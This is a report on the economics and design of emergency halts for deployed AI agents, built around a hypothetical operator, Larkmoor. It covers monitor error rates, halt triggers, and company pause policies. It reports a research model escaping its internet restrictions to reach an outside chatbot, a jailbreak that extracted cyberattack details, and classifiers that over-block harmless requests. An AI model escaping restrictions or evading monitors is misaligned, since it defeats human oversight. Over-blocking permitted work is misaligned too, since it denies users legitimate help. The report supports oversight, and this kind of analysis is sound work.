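| Who bears the cost | Lost service per hour without a fallback | Share the fallback recovers | Lost service per hour with the fallback | Abandoned work, once | Emergency staff per hour | Total for two hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hospitals | $200,000 | 50% | $100,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 | $460,000 |
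| Bank | $500,000 | 60% | $200,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 | $560,000 |
| 150 software firms | $300,000 | 0% | $300,000 | $300,000 | $0 | $900,000 |
| Larkmoor | – | – | – | – | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| All | $1,000,000 | 40% | $600,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 | $2,000,000 |

The halt costs $0.4 million at the outset, in abandoned work that nobody can recover, and $0.8 million for every hour it lasts. Ending it after one hour instead of two would therefore save only 40 percent.

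The table leaves out Larkmoor's lost fees because its customers save the same amount. Counting the fees without subtracting that saving would overstate the total loss. Insurance also moves a loss from one party to another without reducing it. The economist Patrick Anderson made this point after a Microsoft outage, according to Antena 3's *Las 18 horas de desconexión de Microsoft*. Larkmoor should still work out the fees separately, since its managers will be thinking about them.

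The total depends heavily on whether the fallbacks work. If the bank's fixed rules failed, the bank would lose $500,000 of service an hour instead of $200,000, and the halt would cost $2.6 million. If every fallback failed, the halt would cost $2.8 million. The time of day matters too, because a halt at three in the morning would barely affect most programmers. Many of the figures must come from customers, who may exaggerate them to discourage Larkmoor from stopping the agent. Larkmoor could check them against what happened during past maintenance breaks.

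A partial halt can be much cheaper. Suppose Larkmoor disables only the tool that releases payments, again for two hours. The bank loses $60,000 of service an hour, abandons $20,000 of work and pays $30,000 an hour for extra staff, so the halt costs $0.2 million, a tenth as much as the full one. If the partial halt failed to solve the problem and staff then ordered a full one, the two would cost $2.2 million. Trying the partial halt first would therefore reduce the average side-effect cost as long as it worked more than one time in ten. But the ledger doesn't include the harm the agent could do while staff found out whether the partial halt had worked.

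### When a loss becomes a danger

A dollar total measures a late prescription on the same scale as a late software update, so Larkmoor's hospitals need a second list of how long each task can wait before a patient is at risk. For example, an urgent laboratory test might wait an hour and a planned admission several days.

Doubling the length of a halt may more than double these risks. Suppose a hospital needs 50 laboratory tests an hour and its staff can order only 40 by hand. After two hours, 20 tests are waiting, and a nurse can easily pick out the urgent ones. After a day, 240 are waiting, and she may miss an urgent one.

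Losing a service that people don't usually think of as medical can also endanger patients. International Business Times Australia reports that when Microsoft's email service broke down in November 2026, some British hospitals cancelled operations and the outage disrupted urgent referrals, including those for cancer.

Larkmoor could convert these risks into money, as some governments do when they decide how much to spend on road safety. This would make the risks easier to compare, but a large saving at the bank could then hide a serious risk to a few patients. A deadline is more useful than a monetary value for running a halt. If emergency patients can wait 30 minutes for a bed, Larkmoor and the hospital know how soon a nurse has to take over.

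### What large outages have cost

Nobody appears to have published a measured cost for an emergency halt of an AI system. The nearest evidence comes from cloud outages, in which many organisations suddenly lose a service they rely on.

The Microsoft email failure lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, and the consultancy Anderson Economic Group put the losses at about $7 billion. According to Antena 3, Anderson assumed that most of the 430 million users were only inconvenienced, but that up to 26 million on the Thursday and 51 million on the Friday lost enough work to cause an economic loss. This implies about $90 per affected user per day. The estimate depends on how many people really lost work, and Anderson called it a starting point. Some of the work may also have only been delayed, since people could send many of the emails a day later.

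The provider bears only a small part of such losses. *We Let the World Down* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the outage could cost Microsoft nearly $500 million, about 7 percent of Anderson's estimate. Larkmoor's own emergency staff likewise account for only 4 percent of the $2 million. Contracts often give customers credits when a service fails, but these rarely cover their losses. A provider that counted only its own costs would underestimate the damage a halt does to others, though it might also underestimate the damage from failing to halt.

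A single fault can also hit many customers at once. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. According to CRN's *CrowdStrike-Microsoft Outage To Cost $44M Per Fortune 500 Company*, the insurance firm Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion among America's 500 largest companies, an average of $44 million each. For both figures to be right, the average must cover only about 120 affected companies. Health care and banking accounted for 57 percent of the losses.

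Customers who lose an AI agent at the same time can't help one another. If one of Larkmoor's hospitals lost the agent, ambulances could go to the next hospital and an agency could send extra nurses. If all twenty lost it, the next hospital would have the same problem and they would all be calling the same agency. Multiplying one hospital's loss by twenty therefore underestimates the cost. Smaller companies may be especially exposed, because they are likely to depend on the same few leading models, as Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro.

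Other estimates vary widely. Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, failed for more than eight hours in October 2025, affecting an airline, an airport and a telecommunications company. CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* described it as less disruptive than an Amazon outage the week before that may have caused hundreds of millions of dollars in losses. Oxford Economics' *The Hidden Costs of Downtime 2026* (2026) estimated the cost of downtime at $600 billion, based on a survey of 2,000 executives at large companies. That study covers downtime caused by security incidents and includes regulatory fines among the consequences, so its figure does not estimate the cost of a halt. Oxford Economics produced the study with Splunk, which sells security and monitoring software.

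Losses can continue after a service returns. During Microsoft's recovery, servers stopped responding again when traffic came back, and restoring access did not immediately clear the backlog of email, according to an expert quoted in Khaleej Times' *Can businesses rely on cloud services after Microsoft's global outage?* (2026). At Larkmoor's bank, the queue of held payments would grow by 360 an hour, reaching 720 after two hours. Staff would then need three more hours to clear it, which the $2 million does not include.

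An operator can prepare a fallback for an emergency halt and choose which functions to stop first, which should make a halt less costly than an outage. But a halt may last longer. Engineers can bring back a broken email service as soon as they fix it, whereas a halted model may have to stay off until people agree that it is safe.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model to the public on 9 June 2026. It also offered Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defending software against attack. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns about Fable 5 with senior US officials. According to reports summarised in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* (Nolan, 2026), Amazon researchers had used a series of prompts to obtain information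 about cyberattacks that the model was supposed to withhold.

The government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It barred every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. A source familiar with the company told Nolan that it had 90 minutes to comply.

The Commerce Department based the order on its power to control exports. Steptoe, a law firm, explains that giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic would therefore have had to identify foreign users in America as well as abroad. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company cut off everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. American customers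 lost both models even though the order did not target them. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

The government and the company disagreed about whether the danger justified the order. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and reluctantly issued the order after he refused. Semafor reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had used the jailbreak, but it could not establish what evidence the officials had. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations.

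In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic describes the jailbreak as narrow and complains that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor, already known software flaws. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models also found the flaws that, according to Amazon's report, Fable 5 had found. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

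If those examples show everything the jailbreak could unlock, stopping Fable 5 took little away from attackers. But officials worried about what else the model could do. One told Axios that models already on the market did not pose the same risk because they were no more capable than Mythos. Anthropic's tests cover only the examples in Amazon's report, and Anthropic had an interest in the result. The government's public case also has gaps. According to Harvard Law Review, the Commerce Department's letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in particular countries but did not explain which of those uses the models made possible.

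On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for some American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited a little longer.

Anthropic also promised the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. It committed to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a shared security standard for the industry.

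The most immediate change for users was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic reports that the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, and that blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. The company acknowledges that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but does not say how many more. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained of restricted coding tasks and blocked questions about basic biology. These complaints suggest that the disruption was noticeable but do not show how large it was.

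### Who lost what during the 18 days

No public estimate of the losses from the suspension appears to exist. Anthropic wrote that it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and the British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using it, but neither gave a figure for the losses. Because the model had been available for only three days, most customers could probably return to the one they had used the week before. A model that hospitals had relied on for a year would be much harder to replace.

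Some customers may have come to depend on Fable 5 without choosing to. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* says the order mattered especially to companies whose software automatically adopts the latest model. It advises them to check model names, routing rules and fallback settings for calls to the suspended models. Larkmoor's customers could make the same check before an emergency.

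Security professionals argued that the halt had also weakened the defence against the attacks that worried the government. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter claiming that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". It had more than 40 signatories by the Sunday evening (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026), and Fortune (2026) later counted about 100.

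The defenders' loss depends on what they could use instead. If Anthropic was right that ordinary models could find the flaws in Amazon's report, defenders could have used those models for similar work during the suspension. They would have lost more on difficult problems that only Mythos 5 could solve. The halt also took Fable 5 away from attackers who had been using it, but it didn't affect those relying on other models. The letter's claim is plausible, but nobody has shown how many flaws went unrepaired because of the halt.

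The same problem could affect Larkmoor's bank. Suppose a gang of fraudsters finds a way to confuse the agent, and Larkmoor turns it off. The bank would then check payments with old fixed rules while the gang was still active. An estimate based on an ordinary day would miss this, because a halt is more likely during an attack.

### Costs that outlast the halt

Restrictions imposed after a halt can eventually cost more than the halt did. Suppose Larkmoor brings its coding agent back with a filter that blocks one harmless request in 200. If the software firms send 40,000 harmless requests an hour and each blocked one wastes a dollar of a programmer's time, the filter costs $200 an hour. Over a year that comes to about $1.75 million, almost as much as the two-hour halt cost. Larkmoor should record how many harmless requests a new filter blocks and set a date for reviewing it.

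Losing evidence, as when a hard stop wipes a server's memory, can be expensive because it delays the restart. At $0.8 million an hour, an extra day of investigation costs $19.2 million, so even a 5 percent chance of needing one adds nearly $1 million to the expected cost of the halt. Copying the memory first might be worth a short delay if the agent is unlikely to do much harm in the meantime.

A false halt can also make staff slower to act in the next emergency. Suppose that for a year after a false halt, Larkmoor's engineers spend ten extra minutes checking each alarm, and that a real fault does $100,000 of harm a minute. The delay would then add $1 million of harm in a real emergency. With one real emergency every two years on average, the expected cost of the delay is $500,000, which would raise the cost of a false halt from $2 million to $2.5 million. The size of the effect is a guess,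 and it probably depends on how managers treat the person who ordered the halt.

### False halts over a year

Larkmoor estimates the yearly cost of false halts by multiplying the cost of one halt by the number it expects in a year. The $2 million figure from the ledger is enough for a first estimate. At that figure, false halts cost about $2 million a year with either-of-two monitoring, which causes about one a year, and about $0.1 million with two-of-three monitoring, which causes about 0.05 a year after allowing for shared false signals.

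Either-of-two therefore costs $1.9 million a year more. If there is one real emergency every two years and one monitor failure in ten is shared by both monitors, it misses about 0.0027 fewer emergencies a year. The additional false halts are then worthwhile only if a missed emergency would do more than about $700 million of harm ($1.9 million ÷ 0.0027).

If the monitors triggered the $0.2 million partial halt instead, and it worked equally well against real faults, the break-even point would fall to about $70 million. Larkmoor could then justify acting on weaker evidence. A better fallback would have a similar effect because it would reduce the cost of each false halt without making the monitors less sensitive.

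False halts can also have some benefit. If one revealed that a hospital had nobody left who could assign beds, the hospital could train someone before a real emergency. Larkmoor would gain this benefit only if someone recorded what went wrong during the halt and updated the ledger.

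## Setting the threshold for a halt

Once Larkmoor knows roughly what a halt would cost, it can work out how likely a danger must be to justify stopping the agent. Managers can set that probability in advance, but they will find it harder to judge during an emergency whether an alarm makes the danger that likely.

### The break-even probability

Suppose something suggests that Larkmoor's agent is doing harm. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, L the loss that a halt would avert if it is, and C the side-effect cost of the halt. Larkmoor and its customers bear C whether or not the danger is real. If the agent keeps running, they face an expected loss of p × L. Larkmoor should therefore halt when

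p × L > C, which is the same as p > C ÷ L

The two-hour full halt in Larkmoor's ledger costs $2 million. If it would avert a loss of $100 million, the threshold for halting is a 2 percent probability of that loss. Managers who waited until they thought the loss more likely than not would be using a threshold 25 times too high.

L includes only the damage that a halt can still prevent. If $60 million of the $100 million were already lost, L would be $40 million and the threshold would rise to 5 percent.

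A cheaper halt needs less evidence. Disabling only the payment tool costs $0.2 million. If that would avert half the loss, or $50 million, its threshold is 0.4 percent. When both halts are available, Larkmoor also has to compare them. In millions of dollars, the full halt is worth 100p − 2 on average and the partial halt 50p − 0.2, so the full halt is better only above 3.6 percent. Between 0.4 and 3.6 percent, Larkmoor should disable the payment tool and leave the rest of the agent running.

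O'Brien and colleagues recommend the same pattern without doing the arithmetic, with a low threshold for gentle responses such as filtering outputs and a high one for shutdown. Anthropic sets a very low threshold for filtering individual requests. It deliberately blocks some requests that it knows are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin", and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Wrongly blocking a request wastes a little of one user's time, so a small chance of danger justifies blocking it. The same threshold would be far too low for shutting down an agent at twenty hospitals.

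### Why one alarm is weak evidence

Each of Larkmoor's automatic monitors gives a false signal only once in two years. Suppose the company adds a more sensitive alarm that checks the agent's activity every ten minutes. It goes off in 90 percent of checks made during a real emergency and in 0.1 percent of all other checks. Larkmoor expects a real emergency about once in two years, so the chance that one is under way at any given check is about 1 in 100,000.

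It takes nearly two years to make 100,000 checks. On average, one of them coincides with a real emergency, which the alarm has a 90 percent chance of detecting. The other 99,999 checks produce about 100 false alarms. An average of 0.9 out of roughly 100.9 alarms are therefore real, so the probability of a real emergency after a single alarm is only about 0.9 percent.

An alarm with a 0.1 percent false-alarm rate can still often be wrong if real emergencies are rare. People often overlook that low starting probability, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024), on automated detection of structural damage, compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. Even an accurate test can produce many more false positives than real cases, because so few of the people tested are ill.

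At 0.9 percent, Larkmoor should disable the payment tool but not order a full halt. Over 100,000 checks, a full halt after every alarm would cost about $202 million and avert $90 million of losses on average, while a partial halt after every alarm would cost about $20 million and avert $45 million. But the partial halts would interrupt the bank's payments for two hours about once a week, and the bank might look for another supplier.

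### What a second alarm adds

Alarms are easier to combine using odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. Each independent alarm multiplies the odds of danger by its detection rate divided by its false-alarm rate, which here is 0.9 ÷ 0.001, or 900. The first alarm raises the odds from about 0.00001 to 0.009. A second, independent alarm of the same quality raises them to 8.1, a probability of about 89 percent, which easily justifies a full halt.

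But alarms, like the monitors in the stop path, often share causes of error. On the last day of the month, for example, a rush of salary payments might trigger both the payment counter and the AI monitor. The table shows how much this matters, assuming the second alarm still detects 90 percent of the real emergencies that the first catches.

| How often the second alarm repeats a false alarm from the first | Probability of danger after both |
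|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 89% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 10% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 1.6% |

The second alarm can be useful without being fully independent of the first. Even if it repeats one in ten of the first alarm's false alarms, the two together still justify a full halt. If it repeats more than about 22 percent of them, Larkmoor should go no further than the partial halt. Larkmoor can estimate this rate by recording whether the second alarm also goes off each time the first turns out to be false.

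Some companies arrange their monitors in stages. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes small detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass suspicious cases to larger AI systems, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. The later stages have more evidence, so they can clear many false alarms, but they never receive cases that the first stage missed. The same strange behaviour might also mislead every stage, so an operator should not treat their agreement as several independent alarms.

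### How long to keep checking

Staff who receive an alarm usually want to check it before they stop anything. Suppose that a real danger does $1 million of damage a minute until it reaches $100 million, and that a check clears 90 percent of false alarms without ever clearing a real one. If staff intend to halt the agent unless the check clears it, a check of t minutes has an average cost of p × t million dollars, because the damage continues while they look. It saves the $2 million halt in 90 percent of the cases where the alarm is false, which is worth (1 − p) × 0.9 × 2 million dollars. Checking is therefore better than halting immediately if

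t < 1.8 × (1 − p) ÷ p minutes

At a probability of 10 percent, a check is worthwhile if it takes less than about 16 minutes. At 89 percent, the limit is about 13 seconds, which in practice means halting at once.

A check that finds no innocent explanation is evidence of danger. If the probability of danger was 10 percent before the check, it rises to about 53 percent afterwards, because the check would have cleared most false alarms. A second check of equal quality would then have to take less than about 100 seconds to be worth the delay, which is a reason to refuse a request for one more check.

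The limits are shorter if a check can miss a real danger, as happened at La Porte when the operators blamed the high pressure on condensate. With a 5 percent chance of that mistake, the limit at 10 percent falls from 16 minutes to about 12, and at 89 percent even an instant check would do more harm than good.

A partial halt can give staff more time to check before they decide on a full halt. If disabling the payment tool halves the rate of damage, staff who put the probability of danger at 10 percent can spend about 32 minutes checking. Without a partial halt, OpenAI's fixed limit of 30 minutes would suit the same probability if damage grew by about $0.5 million a minute, but it would be much too long for a faster danger.

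Staff will rarely have time to find the cause of a failure before deciding whether to halt the system. In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) warns that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system failed, and recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan before it goes into service. After an alarm, staff should therefore check only whether it is false. Once the agent is off, investigators can work out why it misbehaved.

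### What published error rates can and cannot tell an operator

Larkmoor would like to take its detection and false-alarm rates from published tests, but few of these measure what it needs. For example, the figures Axios gives for Anthropic's sabotage monitoring are detection rates, but an operator also needs the false-alarm rate to interpret an alarm. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that OpenAI has not disclosed how often Control Room stops jobs or how many of those stops followed false alarms.

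A detection rate alone can also mislead, because any monitor catches more harmful requests if it flags more requests overall. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) therefore adjusts each monitor to flag exactly as many harmless requests as the model itself refuses, then compares how many harmful ones each catches. In this comparison, monitors that read the model's internal activity did no better than the model's ordinary refusals.

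Two false-alarm rates may not measure the same thing. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the risk of a false alarm as the chance that a monitor raises one at any step in a safe sequence of text. Larkmoor's 0.1 percent rate applies to a single ten-minute check. With 144 checks a day, the chance of at least one false alarm in a safe day is about 13 percent.

Rates can also change when the monitored system does. *CURA* (2026) tests alarms that warn when an agent operating a computer is likely to fail at its task. The false-alarm rate tripled when the researchers applied their monitor, with the same alarm threshold, to runs planned by a more capable model. If that happened at Larkmoor after an update, a single alarm would mean a 0.3 percent chance of danger, which would no longer justify even the partial halt. Larkmoor should measure the rates again after each update, before relying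 on the old thresholds.

*CURA* also found that stopping agents when an alarm went off cut the share of tasks they fully solved from 80.3 to 72.3 percent, because some of the stopped agents would have succeeded. Handing the flagged tasks over avoided that loss. The study concerned failed tasks rather than dangerous ones, but the result supports having a fallback ready for false alarms too.

### Choosing triggers

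Staff can end up arguing over an estimate of p during an emergency. A good trigger is something they can observe directly and cannot easily explain away, and the plan specifies the action to take when it occurs.

In September 2026, an OpenAI research model found a way past its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected it and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically. This led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", the company said, as quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Someone stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI had no agreed answer to what the alert meant, so better detection would not have helped.

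In October 2026, three US agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published voluntary practices for companies that train and test highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies recommend shutdown policies for unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that break down or show signs of tampering. They also suggest planting canaries, which are decoys that an agent should never touch. A canary makes a good trigger for a halt because a well-behaved agent has almost no reason to set it off.

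Larkmoor could write its triggers like this, with invented limits:

| Signal | Action |
|---|---|
| The agent tries to log in with a decoy password | Cut off the agent for that customer |
| More than 9,000 payments in an hour | Disable payment release |
| The payment monitor sends no report for five minutes | Disable payment release |
| The agent issues itself a new credential | Full halt |

The same guidance contains a definition that is useful for a report written after an incident but poor as a trigger for a halt. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies define a control incident as significant "uninstructed" actions that get around an operator's controls. If an attacker planted the instructions in text that the agent read, the actions count as instructed. During an emergency, nobody may know whether an attacker was involved, and the bank loses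 money just as quickly in both cases.

Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much capability they add, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easily others could find them. The scores would determine how a company responds. They could also help Larkmoor estimate L and how soon the damage would begin. But two experts may score the same jailbreak differently, so the scores are better suited to a decision that can take a day than to an automatic stop. Anthropic acknowledges that any scoring method will be imperfect and that governments have no agreed standard for when to act.

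Too many triggers can make people ignore all of them. O'Brien and colleagues warn that frequent false positives lead to "alert fatigue", in which operators come to see alerts as probable mistakes. Suppose Larkmoor adjusts its alarm to catch 95 percent of emergencies instead of 90, and false alarms double. If tired staff then dismiss one real alarm in ten, they act on only 85.5 percent of emergencies, fewer than before. O'Brien and colleagues recommend recording false positives and missed dangers and using these records to recalibrate the monitors. Grading the alerts also helps, because staff then receive an urgent call only for the few that might require a halt.

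A monitor should also give more weight to rare actions that could do great damage, as Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), recommends for monitors in general. The plan reserves shutdown for cases where a monitor confidently detects seriously misaligned behaviour, after which a more trusted AI system or another safe policy takes over. Requiring confidence makes sense when a halt would be very disruptive and the potential harm is moderate, but if the potential loss is large enough, the break-even rule supports a halt on much weaker evidence.

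### If-then commitments in company policies

AI companies have written another kind of trigger, the if-then commitment, into their safety policies. It is a promise to take a particular precaution if a particular condition is met. The condition is usually a model's ability to do something, such as carry out a serious cyberattack, whereas Larkmoor's triggers concern what its agent is doing now. Holden Karnofsky points out that people can support such commitments without agreeing on whether the dangers are close, as long as they agree on what would be necessary if the dangers appeared.

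METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy, compares the safety policies of twelve developers and lists conditions for halting development among the common elements. METR is a research organisation that helped develop the idea of such policies. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, Google DeepMind's policy called for a response plan when a model reached an "alert threshold", and the plan might include a pause.

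OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of capability. The company promises not to deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. For a model with "Critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its recommendations. A committee of the board oversees the leaders' decisions.

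In August 2026, OpenAI applied the Critical level to Astra, a model it was still developing. For cyberattacks, the level covers a model that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI said that, after early tests, it could not rule this out. It imposed stricter security controls and, as its framework required, slowed Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Being unable to rule out a dangerous capability is a low threshold for action, which the break-even rule suggests is appropriate when the possible loss is very large.

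This is some evidence that if-then commitments can change what a company does. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. But it gave two reasons for slowing down, the Astra results and the break-in at Hugging Face, so the framework alone doesn't explain the slowdown. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* questions whether OpenAI will keep to the policy under commercial pressure.

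A company can also change its commitment, as Anthropic did. The first version of its policy promised to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic released a substantially different version on 24 February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the main reason was a collective action problem, because the total risk depends on every leading developer and a company that slowed down alone would fall behind. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes the change as dialling back the earlier pause language.

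One of the people who developed these policies in 2023 argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that they are useful even when they are not binding. He writes that a main goal was to make companies work urgently on safeguards, and that the embarrassment of falling short might be enough for this. This is plausible for the years before a threshold, but less reassuring at the threshold itself, where a company has to choose between embarrassment and a delay that could hurt it far more.

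OpenAI has since proposed shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. This would reduce the disadvantage of stopping alone. However, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify the exact threshold or how a company would pass the check.

### Where the calculation can mislead

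The break-even rule is only as reliable as its inputs, and the starting probability is mostly a guess. If Larkmoor's estimate of 1 in 100,000 should have been 1 in 10,000, a single alarm would mean an 8.3 percent chance of danger and justify a full halt. At 1 in a million, the same alarm would mean a 0.09 percent chance and would not justify any action. Nobody has enough experience with AI agent emergencies to rule out either figure.

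Larkmoor can deal with some of this uncertainty by working out which starting probabilities would justify a partial halt. With its alarm and costs, the partial halt is the right response to a single alarm if the starting probability is between about 1 in 224,000 and 1 in 24,000. Managers don't need an exact figure if they can agree that the probability is likely to be in that range, but if they can't, their disagreement could change the decision.

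Irreversible losses are harder to fit into this calculation. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control of an AI system would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. Using an average cost makes sense for a company that will face many similar decisions and can recover from the bad ones, but less sense when one mistake would end the company or kill people. A false halt can be undone the next day, so when failing to halt could cause permanent harm, Larkmoor should halt at a lower probability than C ÷ L.

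This argument has a limit, because a large enough loss would justify halting on no evidence. If the loss were $200 billion, a 1 in 100,000 chance of it would have an expected cost of $2 million, so a full halt would break even before any alarm had gone off. In that case, Larkmoor should not run the agent in that form at all, whatever halt threshold it sets.

The company doing the calculation also has an interest in the answer. Suppose a two-hour full halt would cost Larkmoor $0.2 million, including lost fees, and a missed halt would cost it $4 million in compensation. Its own threshold would be 5 percent, although the threshold based on everyone's costs is 2 percent. At 3 percent, Larkmoor would keep running an agent that it should stop. Conversely, if Larkmoor had to pay heavy compensation for missed halts and none for false ones, it would stop the hospitals' agent too readily.

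Similar doubts apply to developers deciding whether to pause. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the company's August pause a positive sign and argued that developers should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) cautions that nothing guarantees they will, and that market pressure will affect how long such efforts last. Larkmoor could reduce its bias by having customers estimate the cost of a halt, having someone independent estimate the loss from a missed one, and fixing the threshold before it knows which decision will be profitable.

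### Fixed limits instead of calculation

These weaknesses support using fixed limits instead of a calculation. A rule to disable payment release above 9,000 payments an hour is quick to apply, and a manager worried about revenue cannot change the result by adjusting a probability. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a rule of this kind in the "fail-closed" design of OpenAI's Control Room. When the service goes down, nobody has to estimate the chance that something dangerous is happening.

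But somebody still has to choose the limit, and that choice depends on the same costs and probabilities. Failing closed is reasonable for research computers because a stopped experiment mostly just delays the company's work. The same rule at Larkmoor's hospitals could leave emergency patients without beds whenever a monitoring service crashed. A fixed limit can also miss a danger that stays below it. An attacker who learned of the payment limit could keep the agent below it, at 8,900 an hour.

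Larkmoor can do the calculation in advance, when it has time to question the estimates, and turn the results into fixed limits for the people on duty. They should be free to halt the agent before it reaches a limit, since they may notice something the plan left out, but not to ignore a limit on their own judgement. If a limit keeps causing false halts, Larkmoor should change it after a review, not during an alarm.

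## Deciding within minutes and deciding when to restart

Fixed limits deal with the dangers that Larkmoor's managers foresaw. Any other alarm needs a human decision, possibly from someone who has just woken up. That person should not have to work out who can act, how long they have to decide, or what happens if nobody is sure.

### The first half-hour after an alarm

Suppose at 2:10 a.m. Larkmoor's monitor reports that the agent is opening records it has no reason to read, at the bank and several hospitals. No automatic trigger has gone off. Larkmoor's procedure might look like this, though the times are invented.

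| Minutes after the alarm | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Software pages the engineer on duty, a security engineer and a manager, and warns the bank and the hospitals to prepare their fallbacks |
| 5 | If nobody has answered, software disables payment release and pages three more people |
| 15 | Unless someone has shown that the alarm is false, the engineer on duty halts the agent at the bank |
| 30 | Unless someone has shown that the alarm is false, two keyholders halt the agent at the hospitals |

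The deadlines match the time the fallbacks need to start. The bank's fixed rules need 15 minutes to take over and a hospital needs 30 to call in a nurse, so the wait is useful even if the engineers learn nothing. Anyone who thinks the danger is likely should act sooner, and the waiting times calculated in the last section are also shorter when the damage grows quickly. Larkmoor should warn hospitals only about alarms that it grades as serious, because it gets a false alarm about once a week and nurses would soon tire of coming in at night for nothing.

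Before stopping anything, the engineer needs to know which customers the alarm concerns, whether their fallbacks are ready, and which unfinished tasks a halt could leave in a dangerous state. The engineer doesn't need to know the cause yet. During this check, the manager phones a named contact at each affected customer, at the host, and at any outside organisation whose data or passwords turn up, so that the engineer doesn't have to delay the halt to make those calls. Somebody should also record each decision and the reason for it, because the next shift may see another part of the same problem.

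### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

Larkmoor's last two deadlines are default-to-stop rules, which halt the system unless someone shows within a set time that the alarm is false. OpenAI announced such a rule for its research systems in August 2026. It covers the most severe alerts, such as a likely violation of a critical security boundary. These alerts page the safety, security and research teams at any hour, and the responders may end the experiment at once. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

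A separate 30-minute target covers the earlier step, from when monitoring detects suspicious activity to when it issues an alert. An hour could therefore pass between detection and the pause even if everyone met both targets.

Under this rule, indecision no longer keeps the system running. Larkmoor's figures show why this can be sensible. A single alarm meant a 0.9 percent chance of danger, which was too low for a full halt. But if staff then run a check that would clear 90 percent of false alarms, and it doesn't clear this one, the chance rises to about 8 percent. That is above the threshold for a full halt, which is about 3 percent even if damage during the check has reduced the avoidable loss from $100 million to $70 million.

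The drawback is more false halts. Of roughly 50 false alarms a year, the check would fail to clear five, so Larkmoor would make about five needless full halts at $2 million each. The rule would avert losses of about $30 million a year on average, so it is worthwhile on these figures. Twenty hospitals might still not accept five needless halts a year, and Larkmoor would do well to look for a better check.

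### The warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

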